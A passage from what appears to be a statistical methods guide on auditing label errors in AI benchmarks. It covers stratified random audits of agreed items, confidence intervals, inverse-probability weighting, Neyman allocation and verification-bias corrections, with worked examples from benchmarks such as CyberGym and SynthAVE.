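Software draws the items at random within each stratum. If the team publishes the random seed, as *DMAIC-Bench* did, outsiders can confirm that nobody picked the items by hand. Sampling rates can differ between strata as long as the team records each rate.

Choosing a number of items to audit is better than choosing a percentage, because precision depends mostly on how many items the auditors read. The share of the dataset matters little unless it is large. *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems that each involve several images, had senior reviewers re-evaluate a random 5% of each week's annotations. A weekly check can catch a problem while there is still time to fix it. But 5% of 400 items is only 20, and finding no errors in 20 items is compatible with an error rate as high as 14%.

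### What the auditors see

Auditors should reach their own verdicts before they learn the label, because knowing that two experts passed an answer may make them read it less critically. In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating new variants of mathematics problems, six STEM PhDs solved each problem themselves and then compared their answers with the label.

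Auditors who know that every item is an agreed one can guess that most of the labels are right, even with the verdicts hidden. The team can remove this clue by mixing in some disagreed items without marking them. A batch can also lead auditors to expect errors. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators received only sections with some sign of an error and reported errors in most of them, though it is hard to tell how much their expectations contributed. The auditors' verdicts on the disagreed items also provide an estimate of the adjudicator's error rate, *a*, which is an input to the formula for residual label error.

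Auditors also need the complete output, which the first graders may not have seen. Wang and Sang found that their software had cut off long outputs, so they included the full outputs in their next round. Their third adjudicator saw neither the classifier's labels nor the annotators'. They still didn't call the resulting labels independent of the classifier, because it had influenced which items were sampled and which went to the adjudicator.

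Auditors with the same training and the same ten minutes as the graders tend to miss the same flaws. In the invented example with easy and hard flaws, they would estimate a total of about 21 shared errors, fewer than half of the actual 46. The auditors therefore need more time than the graders had, and preferably different expertise.

The team should decide how to count "unsure" verdicts before seeing the results, so that it can't choose the rule that makes its labels look best. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 scanned documents sorted into categories, reports unsettled documents separately from correct labels and errors. That is a sensible default, since some of these items may be contestable. The team should also fix the sample size in advance, because if it keeps adding items until the error rate looks acceptable, it will underestimate that rate.

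The audit should also have a rule for when an auditor contradicts the label. Sending the item to a senior reviewer filters out mistaken objections. But if nobody rechecks the labels that the auditor confirmed, agreement goes unchecked, as it did in the original procedure, and the senior reviewer can only lower the error count. Having two people audit each item separately helps, as does sending the senior reviewer a random sample of the confirmed labels.

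### From audited items to an error rate

An audit should report how often the auditors overturned the agreed label. Some projects take a suitable sample but report a different figure. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) had two people review 200 randomly chosen reasoning traces on which two language models had agreed. The reviewers agreed with each other on over 95% of error positions, which the paper takes as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable. But the reviewers could have agreed just as often if they had overturned a tenth of the models' labels. *OMIBench* likewise reports a kappa of about 0.86 instead of an error rate.

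To combine the strata, let N be the number of agreed items, and let Nₖ be the number of them in stratum k. If the auditors review nₖ items from that stratum and overturn xₖ of the labels, the estimated hidden error rate is

h ≈ Σ (Nₖ/N) × (xₖ/nₖ).

Each audited item represents Nₖ/nₖ items in its stratum. Leaving out these weights gives too much influence to whichever stratum the team sampled most heavily.

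In the invented example, both graders passed 746 outputs, of which 46 are flawed. If careful auditors review 200 of the 746, they should find about 12 flawed ones. Each audited output stands for 3.73 outputs, so the estimate is 45 shared errors, close to the true 46. Both graders also failed 166 outputs. If the auditors review 50 of these and overturn none, the estimate of h is 45/912, or 4.9%.

The sample of 200 contained 12 errors, but another random sample of the same size might have contained 8 or 17. The estimate therefore needs an interval, which can be calculated in several ways.

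| Method | 95% interval for the number of shared errors |
|---|---|
| **Normal approximation, allowing for the size of the stratum** | 24 to 66 |
| **Exact, allowing for the size of the stratum** | 27 to 71 |
| **Exact binomial, treating the stratum as unlimited** | 23 to 76 |

The normal approximation is the easiest to calculate by hand, but it is symmetrical around the estimate and puts the upper end too low when errors are rare. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is a safe default, though it is a little wide here because the auditors read more than a quarter of the stratum. Under any of these methods, the 200 reviews imply at least a couple of dozen shared errors, and possibly two or three times that many. In a large stratum, halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many reviews.

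The usual formula for the uncertainty of a weighted estimate adds up a term for each stratum:

SE² = Σ (Nₖ/N)² × pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ × (1 − nₖ/Nₖ),

where pₖ = xₖ/nₖ and SE is the standard error. If the auditors find no errors in a stratum, pₖ is zero and so is its term, as if the team knew for certain that the stratum was free of errors. In the example, the 50 audited fails would add nothing to the standard error, even though the exact binomial limit allows for about 10 sound outputs among the 166 fails.

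The team can correct the 12 errors the auditors find before it releases the dataset, but about 33 would remain among the 546 unaudited passes. If the team rewrites the guidelines and regrades everything, it needs a fresh sample to measure the new error rate.

### When the auditors find no errors

If the true error rate is h, a random sample of n items contains no errors with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of h at which this probability falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make an error-free sample less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately h = 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 60 reviews without an error, the limit is about 5%.

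The next table gives the exact number of reviews needed to bring the limit down to a chosen level, with zero, one or two errors found.

| Errors found | For a limit of 5% | For a limit of 2% | For a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |

The top row is the best case. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. A team that wants to show its error rate is below 1% should therefore plan for more than 299 reviews, even if its labels are very good.

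These limits account only for chance in which items were sampled. They are valid only if the auditors would have recognised an error in the sample and the items are independent of one another.

### CyberGym

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent tries to reproduce a known software vulnerability by writing an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked whether each task's description, patch and program versions all concern the same defect. A language model labelled every task twice, in separate rounds with the same prompt. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and human experts settled the other 107.

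To look for mistakes made in both rounds, Ding and Wu drew 90 of the agreed tasks for review. Two reviewers examined each task without seeing the original label or the model's reports.

| Agreed label | Tasks | Reviewed | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No inconsistency found** | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| **Repaired version still contains a defect that fits the description** | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| **Description and patch both concern another defect** | 98 | 18 | 0 |
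| **Misleading description** | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| **Unrelated patch** | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The weighted estimate of the error rate is (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400. The unweighted rate of 2/90, or 2.2%, is too high because both errors came from a stratum in which the reviewers read one task in six, compared with one in 28 of the tasks labelled consistent.

The reviews also revealed the cause of each error. In one task, the model judged the repaired program from an incomplete patch and overlooked a later fix already in the code. In the other, it counted a defect in a function that the description did not cover. Each mistake occurred in both rounds, and better instructions might prevent it.

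The estimate of 12 is very uncertain. An exact interval for 2 errors in 25 runs from 1% to 26%, so the stratum with 149 tasks could contain anywhere from one or two wrong labels to 39. Although 40 reviews found no errors in the largest stratum, up to 7.5% of its labels could still be wrong by the rule of three, or about 85 of the 1,134. These errors would be more serious, because they would be defective tasks that both rounds had passed. With 85 such errors, the share of CyberGym tasks with inconsistent materials would be 28% instead of the published 22.4%. Reviewing 149 tasks from this stratum without finding an error would have reduced the upper limit to about 23.

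Ding and Wu don't treat 0.85% as an upper limit or use it to adjust their published counts. They also note that the 7.5% does not account for reviewer errors. A task was examined further if a reviewer disagreed with the original label, but not if both reviewers confirmed it.

In 4 of the 107 disputed tasks, the model's two labels were both wrong but different. If about 12 other tasks got the same wrong label twice, the two rounds matched in about three-quarters of the cases where both were wrong. This is a rough figure based on very few errors, but it suggests that having five possible labels exposed only a small part of the shared mistakes.

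### SynthAVE

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) audited more items and used the result to estimate the accuracy of the whole dataset. The dataset contains 12,726 artificial product listings in four languages. Each label indicates whether a stated attribute of the product, such as its colour, is correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the text.

Each listing received two verdicts. The first was the label supplied by the process that generated the listing, and the second was the majority vote of 21 automated judges (seven language models with three prompts each). The two verdicts matched on 11,310 listings (88.9%), and a human expert decided the other 1,416.

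An annotator then reviewed 400 of the matching cases, 100 in each language. In 100 of these, all 21 judges had agreed with one another, while in the other 300 the vote was split. The annotator overturned 12 labels, all of them from split votes. Dividing 12 by 400 gives 3.0%, but the sample contained too many split votes. Unanimous votes make up 40.8% of the matching cases, so the weighted hidden error rate is

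0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4.0% = 2.37%.

Before the audit, the original labels appeared to be 92.6% accurate because the calculation counted every matching label as correct. The hidden errors affect 0.889 × 2.37% = 2.1% of all labels, so including them lowers the figure to 90.5%. For the released dataset, the expert had settled the disputed cases, so the calculation includes only the hidden errors and the estimated accuracy is 97.9%.

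The judges' own score needs the same correction. Their majority vote matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, but it was also wrong wherever it agreed with a wrong original label. If the audit is right, the majority vote's true accuracy is about 92.9%.

Scarinci and colleagues give a 95% interval of 96.7% to 99.0% for the accuracy of the released labels, but it reflects only the uncertainty from finding 12 errors in 300 split votes. They set the error rate for unanimous votes to exactly zero, although finding no errors in 100 reviews is consistent with a rate of up to 3%. At that rate, nearly 140 of the roughly 4,600 unanimous labels would be wrong, or about 1.1% of the dataset, and the estimated accuracy would fall to 96.8%. If both error rates were at their upper limits, accuracy would be about 95.7%, although this is unlikely.

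The unanimous group in SynthAVE may well be very accurate, and the judges' verdict also had to match a label from the process that wrote the listing. But Scarinci and colleagues estimate that the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than agreement among 21 independent judges would be. When Kohli tested nine judges on a different task, 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

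The 97.9% figure is also correct only if the expert who settled the disputed cases was never wrong. If that expert erred on 5% of them, another 71 labels would be wrong, or 0.6% of the dataset. An audit that included some of the disputed cases could have measured the expert's error rate.

The annotator was unsure about six labels. Counting them as correct gives an overturn rate of 3.0%, leaving them out gives almost the same rate, and counting them as errors gives 4.5%. Scarinci and colleagues report all three, which is good practice because it shows readers how much the choice matters.

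A more serious problem is that the annotator could see the majority vote while deciding whether to overturn it. A second annotator worked without seeing the vote or the first annotator's decisions, but the published results of this check are inconsistent. The second annotator reportedly overturned 5 labels and agreed with the first on 395 of the 400. Since the first overturned 12, they must have differed on at least 7. The 5 may be the number of cases on which they differed, in which case the second annotator overturned more labels than reported. Both annotators were also researchers on the project. The second review is therefore weak evidence that 12 is the right number.

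Scarinci and colleagues advise readers to treat differences between systems of less than about two percentage points as unresolved. That is reasonable given the estimated error rate, although shared errors that favour one system could also distort larger differences.

### Related items

The intervals above treat the audited items as independent. Ten answers to the same question, or ten variants of the same problem, provide less evidence than ten unrelated items because they may all be right or wrong for the same reason.

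In VeRA, a language model turns a mathematics problem into a program that produces new versions of the problem and calculates their answers. Auditors found no errors in 209 new versions, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. However, the 209 versions came from only 149 original problems, and versions of the same problem share the code that calculates the answer. Counting each original problem once raises the limit to 2.0%. Cheng and colleagues report both limits. The labels came from code rather than two graders, so the audit doesn't measure concordant errors, but the same adjustment applies to agreed items that are related.

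Counting each group once is the most cautious approach, because it assumes that items in a group are always right or wrong together. When items are only partly related, Kohli's formula for the effective number of judges can be applied to the items in a group. If errors on answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, five such answers count as about 2.3 independent ones, so 200 outputs, with five answers to each of 40 questions, count as about 91. If no errors are found, the upper limit is then 3.2% instead of 1.5%.

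The effect can be much larger when there are only a few groups. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, studied an AI system that reviews code. An automated scorer found no false claims among the system's 178 claims about defects, which by the rule of three would put the error rate at no more than about 1.7%. But the claims came from repeated runs on only eight test cases. If all the claims about a test case were right or wrong together, eight clean cases would allow an error rate of up to 31%. The correct limit is probably between these two figures, and Kwon did not use the rule of three to limit the actual error rate.

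The problem is easier to avoid when drawing the sample. *DMAIC-Bench* took at most one item from each agent run, and no more than seven from any one agent.

### Audits of human experts

Models gave the first-pass verdicts in CyberGym and SynthAVE, so the hidden error rates in those benchmarks may not apply to pairs of human experts. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial example with human experts. It tests whether a language model can choose the response that best fits a fictional character's personality and past. To create the answer key, three experts compared candidate responses written by models. If all three chose the same response and considered it acceptable unchanged, it became the correct answer. Otherwise, a senior expert decided.

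Four other experts then audited 176 of the 673 finished questions, with two chosen at random for each combination of character and stage of life. Three of them answered all 176 without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did so on the other 19. The fourth expert reviewed those 19 and kept every key.

The audit changed none of the answers to the 176 sampled questions, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.7%. But this limit applies to the whole answer key, including questions the senior expert had decided. Only about a third of the answers had gone straight into the key because the first three experts agreed. If the sample had the same proportion, it contained about 59 of these answers, which gives an upper limit of 5% for the agreed answers.

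The auditors also had an easier question than the original panel. The wrong options were responses written for other characters, so the auditors judged only whether the keyed answer was the best of the four, not whether the panel had overlooked a better response. The result is still encouraging, because three people who had not helped build the benchmark rarely chose a different answer. It is weaker evidence about tasks such as checking a proof or a medical answer, where an expert has to notice a flaw without any hint from the question.

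### Using a model as the auditor

A language model can audit thousands of items for little money, which would solve the problem of small samples. But if it misses the same flaws as the graders, it will confirm their wrong labels, and a larger sample will make the mistaken result look more precise.

Peng and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check all 673 questions with the answer key visible, and it reported no problems. On 19 of the 176 questions in the human audit, however, one of the three experts had chosen a different answer. The model may have been right to accept those keys, since the fourth expert accepted them too, but its results did not show which questions a careful person might dispute.

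Kwon had a second model recheck 40 of the scorer's verdicts, and it agreed with all 40. Kwon does not call this verification, because the two models could share errors. Even if the second model were perfect, the scorer's error rate could still be about 7%. The sample also included none of the scorer's rejections of claims from Kwon's own system, so it could not show whether those rejections were justified.

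In the example with 746 joint passes, suppose an auditing model detects only one in six of the shared errors. It would find about 2 in a sample of 200, which gives an estimate of 7 or 8 among all 746, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 1 to 27. The true number, 46, is far outside that interval. Auditing all 746 passes would eliminate sampling error, but the model would still find only about 8 errors. Human experts therefore need to review at least a random sample of the items the model approved, with enough time to find the errors it missed.

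## Dividing review effort and correcting the score

A random audit of agreed items can correct the benchmark score as well as estimate how many labels are wrong. Every item must have some chance of review, which can be small as long as the team knows what it is. Disagreement-triggered adjudication reviews every disputed item and no agreed ones, so the reviewed items cannot represent the agreed ones, however many disputes the adjudicator settles. *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, from Statistics Canada, gives the general rule in survey sampling that no unbiased estimate of a total is possible if some units can never enter the sample.

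### Weighting each review

If an item had a one-in-four chance of review, it stands for itself and three others like it, so it counts four times. This is inverse-probability weighting. Horvitz and Thompson gave the general formula in 1952, and *Unequal probability sampling*, a textbook chapter, calls the multiplier the design weight. Let πᵢ be the chance that item i had of being reviewed, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the reviewer passed it and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of sound outputs is

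Σ Aᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the reviewed items.

In the invented example of 1,000 outputs, the adjudicator reviewed all 88 or so disputed outputs, so each has a weight of 1. All were flawed, so they add nothing to the count of sound outputs. The auditors read 200 of the 746 agreed passes, which gives each one they read a weight of 3.73, and found 188 sound. They also read 50 of the 166 agreed fails and found none sound. The estimate is 188 × 3.73, or about 701 sound outputs, which is a pass rate of 70.1%, compared with a recorded rate of 74.6% and a true rate of 70%. The exact interval for shared errors among the agreed passes is 27 to 71, which puts the corrected rate between 67.5% and 71.9%.

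The team can get the same answer by starting from the recorded labels and subtracting the errors. If Lᵢ is the recorded label, the corrected number of passes is

(recorded passes) + Σ (Aᵢ − Lᵢ)/πᵢ,

which here is 746 − 12 × 3.73 = 701. This version is safer when the sample size is left to chance. Suppose software selects each agreed pass independently with probability 200/746, so that it might pick 185 outputs or 215. The first formula then has a standard error of about 44 outputs, because the estimate rises and falls with the size of the sample. The second has a standard error of about 11, because only the overturned labels carry a weight.

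Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, used this kind of correction to estimate how much US private grant money went to universities for research. A rule-based classifier and three language models labeled 121,070 grant descriptions, and people labeled a random sample of 651. Eight ways of turning the machine labels into predictions gave totals between $12.5 billion and $15.0 billion. After correction with the human sample, the eight totals were within $0.4 billion of one another.

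Corrections can be large. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used an automated pipeline to count the regulated variables in published decision-tree models, then checked a weighted sample by hand and multiplied one of its main counts by 0.415 as a result. A single multiplier is right for a subgroup only if the pipeline makes errors there at the same rate as elsewhere. A benchmark that compares models should therefore audit each model's outputs as a separate stratum, since graders may miss more of one model's flaws than another's.

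### The same correction in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when mainly the patients with abnormal test results have a biopsy. Accuracy figures based only on the biopsied patients have verification bias. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this in 1983. For each test result, they used the disease rate among verified patients to estimate how many unverified patients had the disease.

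*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients who had a biopsy, 50 of the 55 with cancer had abnormal scans, a sensitivity of 91%. Applying the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and about 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67/117, or 57%.

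The graders' apparent detection rate of 83% in the 1,000-output example needs the same correction. The audit implies 45 missed flaws in addition to the 254 on record, and counting them lowers the rate to its true value of 70%.

Cronin and Vickers warn that the correction is unstable when reviewers find only a few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Each cancer found represents ten patients, so one biopsy result can change the conclusion of a 500-patient study. An audit of 40 agreed passes would be just as unstable, since each error found would represent about 19 outputs.

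*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains that the method also assumes the decision to verify a patient depends only on recorded information. This assumption can fail in a clinic if a doctor orders a biopsy because of an unrecorded symptom. It would also fail in an audit if reviewers picked outputs that looked suspicious. Choosing outputs at random avoids the problem. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests, where the chance of verification can depend on all the results together, much as the chance of auditing an output can depend on both graders' verdicts.

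The chances of selection can change during a study. In *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, a study of depression in early pregnancy, the researchers planned to interview 54% of the women who screened positive and 6% of those who screened negative. Fewer women screened positive than expected, so the researchers changed the plan and sampled one in six of those who screened negative. An AI project can adjust its audit in the same way if it records which sampling rate applied to each item.

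### Splitting an audit budget

Suppose the team can afford 250 audits and must divide them between the agreed passes and the agreed fails. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934, gives the most precise overall estimate. It makes the number of audits in a stratum proportional to

Nₖ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)),

where Nₖ is the size of the stratum and pₖ its error rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome. If nearly every label in a stratum is right, a few audits are enough to establish its error rate closely, so the extra audits are more useful elsewhere.

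Before the audit, the team might guess that 6% of the 746 passes and 1% of the 166 fails are wrong. The formula gives 746 × 0.237 = 177 for the passes and 166 × 0.099 = 16.5 for the fails, so about 229 of the 250 audits go to passes and 21 to fails. The next table compares this split with simpler ones. The last two columns give the standard error of the corrected number of passes, first if the guess is right and then if 10% of the fails are wrong.

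| Allocation | Passes audited | Fails audited | Guess is right | 10% of fails wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | 125 | 125 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| **Proportional to size** | 204 | 46 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| **Halfway between proportional and Neyman** | 217 | 33 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| **Neyman** | 229 | 21 | 10.3 | 14.1 |

Neyman allocation barely improves on proportional allocation when the guess is right, and does noticeably worse when the guess is wrong. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves that mixtures of the two rules have a flat region around the optimum, so a small departure from the best split makes little difference. The team would also learn very little about the fails by auditing only 21 of them. Even if the auditors found no errors in those 21, the error rate among fails could be as high as 13%.

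The worst mistake is to guess that a stratum has no errors, because Neyman allocation then assigns it no audits and its items again have no chance of review. This mistake is easy to make with agreed items, since two experts have already approved the labels.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested the effect of using apparent certainty to allocate human labels. They wanted to estimate how often the evidence cited by each of 19 question-answering systems supported its answers. Every answer had an automatic score, but they had only enough human labels for a quarter of the answers. They divided the answers into ten groups by score and compared proportional allocation with a Neyman-style rule that used the scores to predict where human verdicts would vary.

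The Neyman-style rule reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, nearly halving it for one, but raised it by 71.7% for another. The answers in that system's top group had scores close to 1, so the rule cut the group's quota from 25 labels to five. But people judged 23% of those answers unsupported. Liu and colleagues recommend proportional allocation within score groups as a starting point.

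Koomullil reached a similar conclusion about Neyman allocation based on a model's predicted errors. The method did badly when the predictions were poorly calibrated, and its confidence intervals missed the true total too often when some items had almost no chance of review. Setting a minimum chance of review for every item helped with both problems but didn't eliminate the harm from poor predictions.

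Other results are more favourable. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a smaller model to predict where a larger one's results would vary, and on average needed 22.9% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. A team can also learn the error rates as it goes, using an algorithm like the one in *TS-Neyman* (2026), which keeps adjusting the allocation as labels arrive. But learning the rates this way makes the uncertainty harder to calculate. When Liu and colleagues used a pilot round to set the quotas and then pooled all the labels, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

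According to the formula in *Stratification*, the optimal number of reviews in a stratum is inversely proportional to the square root of the time each review takes. A stratum of long proofs that take four times as long to check as short answers would get half as many reviews as it otherwise would.

### Repairing labels or measuring the score

Auditing agreed items takes expert time away from disagreements, where a review usually fixes more labels. In the running example, if unreviewed disputes keep the first grader's verdict, about half of them end up with the wrong label, so reviewing a dispute corrects about half a label on average. Reviewing an agreed pass corrects only 0.06 of a label, about an eighth as much.

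Dividing third readings between disputed and agreed items can leave more labels wrong but give a better score. Suppose the team can pay for only 88 third readings, enough to cover every dispute. If it uses them all on disputes, 46 labels remain wrong and the score is 4.6 points too high. If it instead uses half on disputes and half on a random sample of agreed items (36 passes and 8 fails), about 66 labels remain wrong, because about 22 disputed labels stay wrong and checking the sample corrects only two or three of the shared errors. But the weighted score is right on average, with a standard error of 2.9 points.

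The better split depends on how people will use the dataset. A team that wants to train a model or an automated judge on the labels needs as many correct labels as possible, so it should settle the disputes first. A team that mainly publishes a pass rate should give up some dispute reviews if it has no other way to make room for an audit. In the full example, it would be better to keep adjudicating every dispute and do the 250 audits in addition. This would add about 12% to the 2,088 readings already needed, and a somewhat larger percentage to the hours, because careful audits take longer.

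Even for measurement, the goal may be to make a decision about a model rather than to get the most precise estimate. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers how to choose which prompts to label when deciding on a model update. It shows that Neyman allocation can assign too few labels to the prompts that most limit how strong the evidence for a decision can become. Similarly, a benchmark with a pass mark might need more audits of the outputs that could move a model across that mark.

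### Combining automated scores, graders and an adjudicator

In 1970, Tenenbein proposed double sampling, in which a cheap, error-prone classifier labels a large sample and an expensive, accurate one labels part of it. The estimate combines both sets of labels, and Tenenbein worked out how large each sample should be for a given budget. In a project with two graders and an adjudicator, the graders are the cheap classifier and the adjudicator is the accurate one.

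*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a third layer, an automated score for every item. The method has five steps.

1. A classifier, such as a language model, scores every item.
2. Software selects a random subset, and two people label each item in it.
3. Software selects a random part of that subset for the adjudicator. Items on which the two people disagreed can have a higher chance of selection.
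4. A statistical model learns from the adjudicated items to predict the adjudicator's verdict, using the automated score, the two human labels and other recorded features. The adjudicator's actual verdicts then correct these predictions.
5. A second model predicts the corrected values from the automated score and features alone, which exist for every item. The items with human labels then correct this second set of predictions.

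Let A be the adjudicator's verdict, with 1 for a flaw and 0 for none, and let μ be the first model's prediction of it. V is 1 if the item went to the adjudicator and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the chance it had of going there. Step 4 replaces the human labels with

M = μ + (V/ρ)(A − μ).

For example, suppose both graders passed an output, the model predicts a 5% chance of a flaw, and such outputs have a 10% chance of being adjudicated. If the adjudicator doesn't review the output, M is 0.05. If the adjudicator reviews it, M is 0.05 + 0.95/0.1 = 9.55 if it is flawed and 0.05 − 0.05/0.1 = −0.45 if it is sound. These values don't make sense as labels for individual outputs, but their average is correct. If 6% of such outputs are flawed, M averages exactly 0.06, even though the model predicted 0.05.

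Step 5 applies the same correction again. With g for the second model's prediction, R for whether the item received human labels, and π for its chance of receiving them, the final value for each item is

Y = g + (R/π)(μ − g) + (RV/πρ)(A − μ).

The average of Y over all items estimates the share that are flawed. Chew and Williams divide the items into five parts and predict each part with models trained on the other four, so that no model is tested on its own training data.

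The method requires both selections to be random, with known, nonzero probabilities, which can depend on recorded information such as the graders' labels. It also requires the adjudicator's verdicts to be correct. The graders don't have to be accurate or make independent errors, so the method remains valid when they make the same mistakes.

Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated data with 50,000 items, of which about 10% received human labels, and on Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. They mostly estimated a slope, which measures how the chance of a label changes with some characteristic of the item. Comparing two models' flaw rates is the same kind of problem. When they treated the graders' majority label as the truth, the slope was badly off and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. The estimated overall share of positive labels was nearly right, because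 false positives and false negatives almost cancelled out, but its intervals contained the true value only 43% to 82% of the time.

The new method and a simpler one that used only the adjudicated human labels both gave intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time. When the graders' labels were informative, the new method had a root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of the mistake, 10% to 17% lower than the simpler method's. In the hardest simulation, where the graders and the classifier were unreliable and adjudication was rare, the new method gave almost no improvement.

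Both the predictions and the weights were necessary. When Chew and Williams used the weights without the first model, the error was 2.5 to 3 times as large. In the hardest simulation, some items had weights so large that two of the 200 runs produced absurd estimates. When they used the predictions without the correction, the intervals were far too narrow, containing the true slope 65% of the time in the easiest simulation and 7% in the hardest.

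Chew and Williams also tried guaranteeing agreed items at least a 5% chance of adjudication, and it made little difference. In their simulations, agreed items were already about one-eleventh as likely to be adjudicated as disagreed items. In the standard version of the scenario they used for this test, that chance was already at least 5%, so the guarantee changed nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that agreed items can go unreviewed. If agreed items had no chance of adjudication, ρ would be zero for them and the formula would not work, which is why Chew and Williams recommend a minimum.

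### When the auditors also miss flaws

All these corrections treat the last reviewer's verdict as correct. In the running example, suppose the auditors detect only 80% of the flaws that both graders missed. They would find about 10 in their sample of 200 instead of 12, and estimate 37 shared errors instead of 45. Dividing 37 by 0.8 gives about 46, the true number, but only because 80% is the correct detection rate. Assuming 95% would give 39, and assuming 60% would give 62.

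Auditors can also raise false alarms. Let t be the true share of flawed outputs in the stratum, s the auditors' detection rate and α the share of sound outputs they wrongly flag. The share they flag is v = st + α(1 − t), so

t = (v − α)/(s − α).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for human verification of AI answers. The formula requires the two error rates to be known or estimated separately. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal when flaws are rare. In a sample of 200 agreed passes with 12 flaws, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 9 false alarms, almost as many as the flaws the auditors correctly find.

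According to Evans, Guttman and colleagues, Bross showed in 1954 that correcting the bias requires both error rates, and Tenenbein later proposed double sampling to estimate them. That method assumes that the second classifier never errs, but later work relaxed the assumption. Johnson and Kotz (1986), in *Estimation from Binomial Data with Classifiers of Known and Unknown Imperfections*, combined a test method with a standard method to estimate the test's error rates, and *Interval estimation for a proportion using a double-sampling scheme* covers the case where both classifiers err. For a benchmark, the most direct way to estimate the auditors' error rates is to have a slower and better-equipped panel recheck a random sample of their work, including labels they confirmed. The panel will also make errors, though its error rate should be lower.

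A larger audit does not reduce the auditors' own errors. Chew and Williams simulated an adjudicator who was wrong on 5% of items, and more often on one kind of item than another. Their method's intervals then contained the true slope only 78% of the time, down from 94%. In Koomullil's grant data, changing the human reader changed the estimated total by $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. Koomullil's final reference combined the verdicts of three readers, who discussed the 152 descriptions they had disagreed on. It used their shared verdict on the other 499 without further review.

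## Looking for shared errors without a random sample

Most of the expert time in a random audit goes to labels that turn out to be right. A team without enough expert time for one can look for shared errors by having a language model reread the items, planting known flaws and counting how many the graders miss, estimating the missed flaws from the overlap between the graders' findings, or fitting a statistical model to the verdicts. Rereading by a model finds real errors but doesn't show how many there are in total. The other methods estimate the total, but the estimate depends on an assumption about how hard the flaws are to notice, which the team can't check from the verdicts.

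### Having a model reread the items

The models evaluate each item without its label. Experts then review the items where the models' outputs contradict the label, which produces a list of confirmed errors.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues tried this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), using four datasets whose labels mark whether one text is factually consistent with another. They took 160 examples from each dataset and had two older models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, judge them with four differently worded prompts. Two experts then judged every example where the models' combined verdict contradicted the label. The experts saw neither the label nor the models' verdict, and they discussed the examples they disagreed on.

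| Dataset | Models contradicted the label | Experts confirmed an error | Share of contradictions confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BEGIN (dialogue)** | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| **MNBM (summaries)** | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| **VitaminC (fact checking)** | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| **PAWS (paraphrases)** | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The error rates of 6% to 21% are minimums for these samples, because every label the models endorsed counted as correct. If 5% of the endorsed BEGIN labels were wrong, that dataset's error rate would be 24.5%.

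Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. Some of that gain came from how labels were flagged for review, as happens when laboratories retest only conflicting results. Models that took no part in the flagging also improved, GPT-4o by nine percentage points and Llama 3 by three.

The same experiment provides a rare direct measurement of unanimous human errors. Nahum and colleagues also had three crowd workers judge 100 examples from each dataset. Of the examples that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. These workers had few qualifications, so experts should do much better. But the two experts also missed contradictions at first. When they discussed their disagreements, 69% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had noticed something the other had missed.

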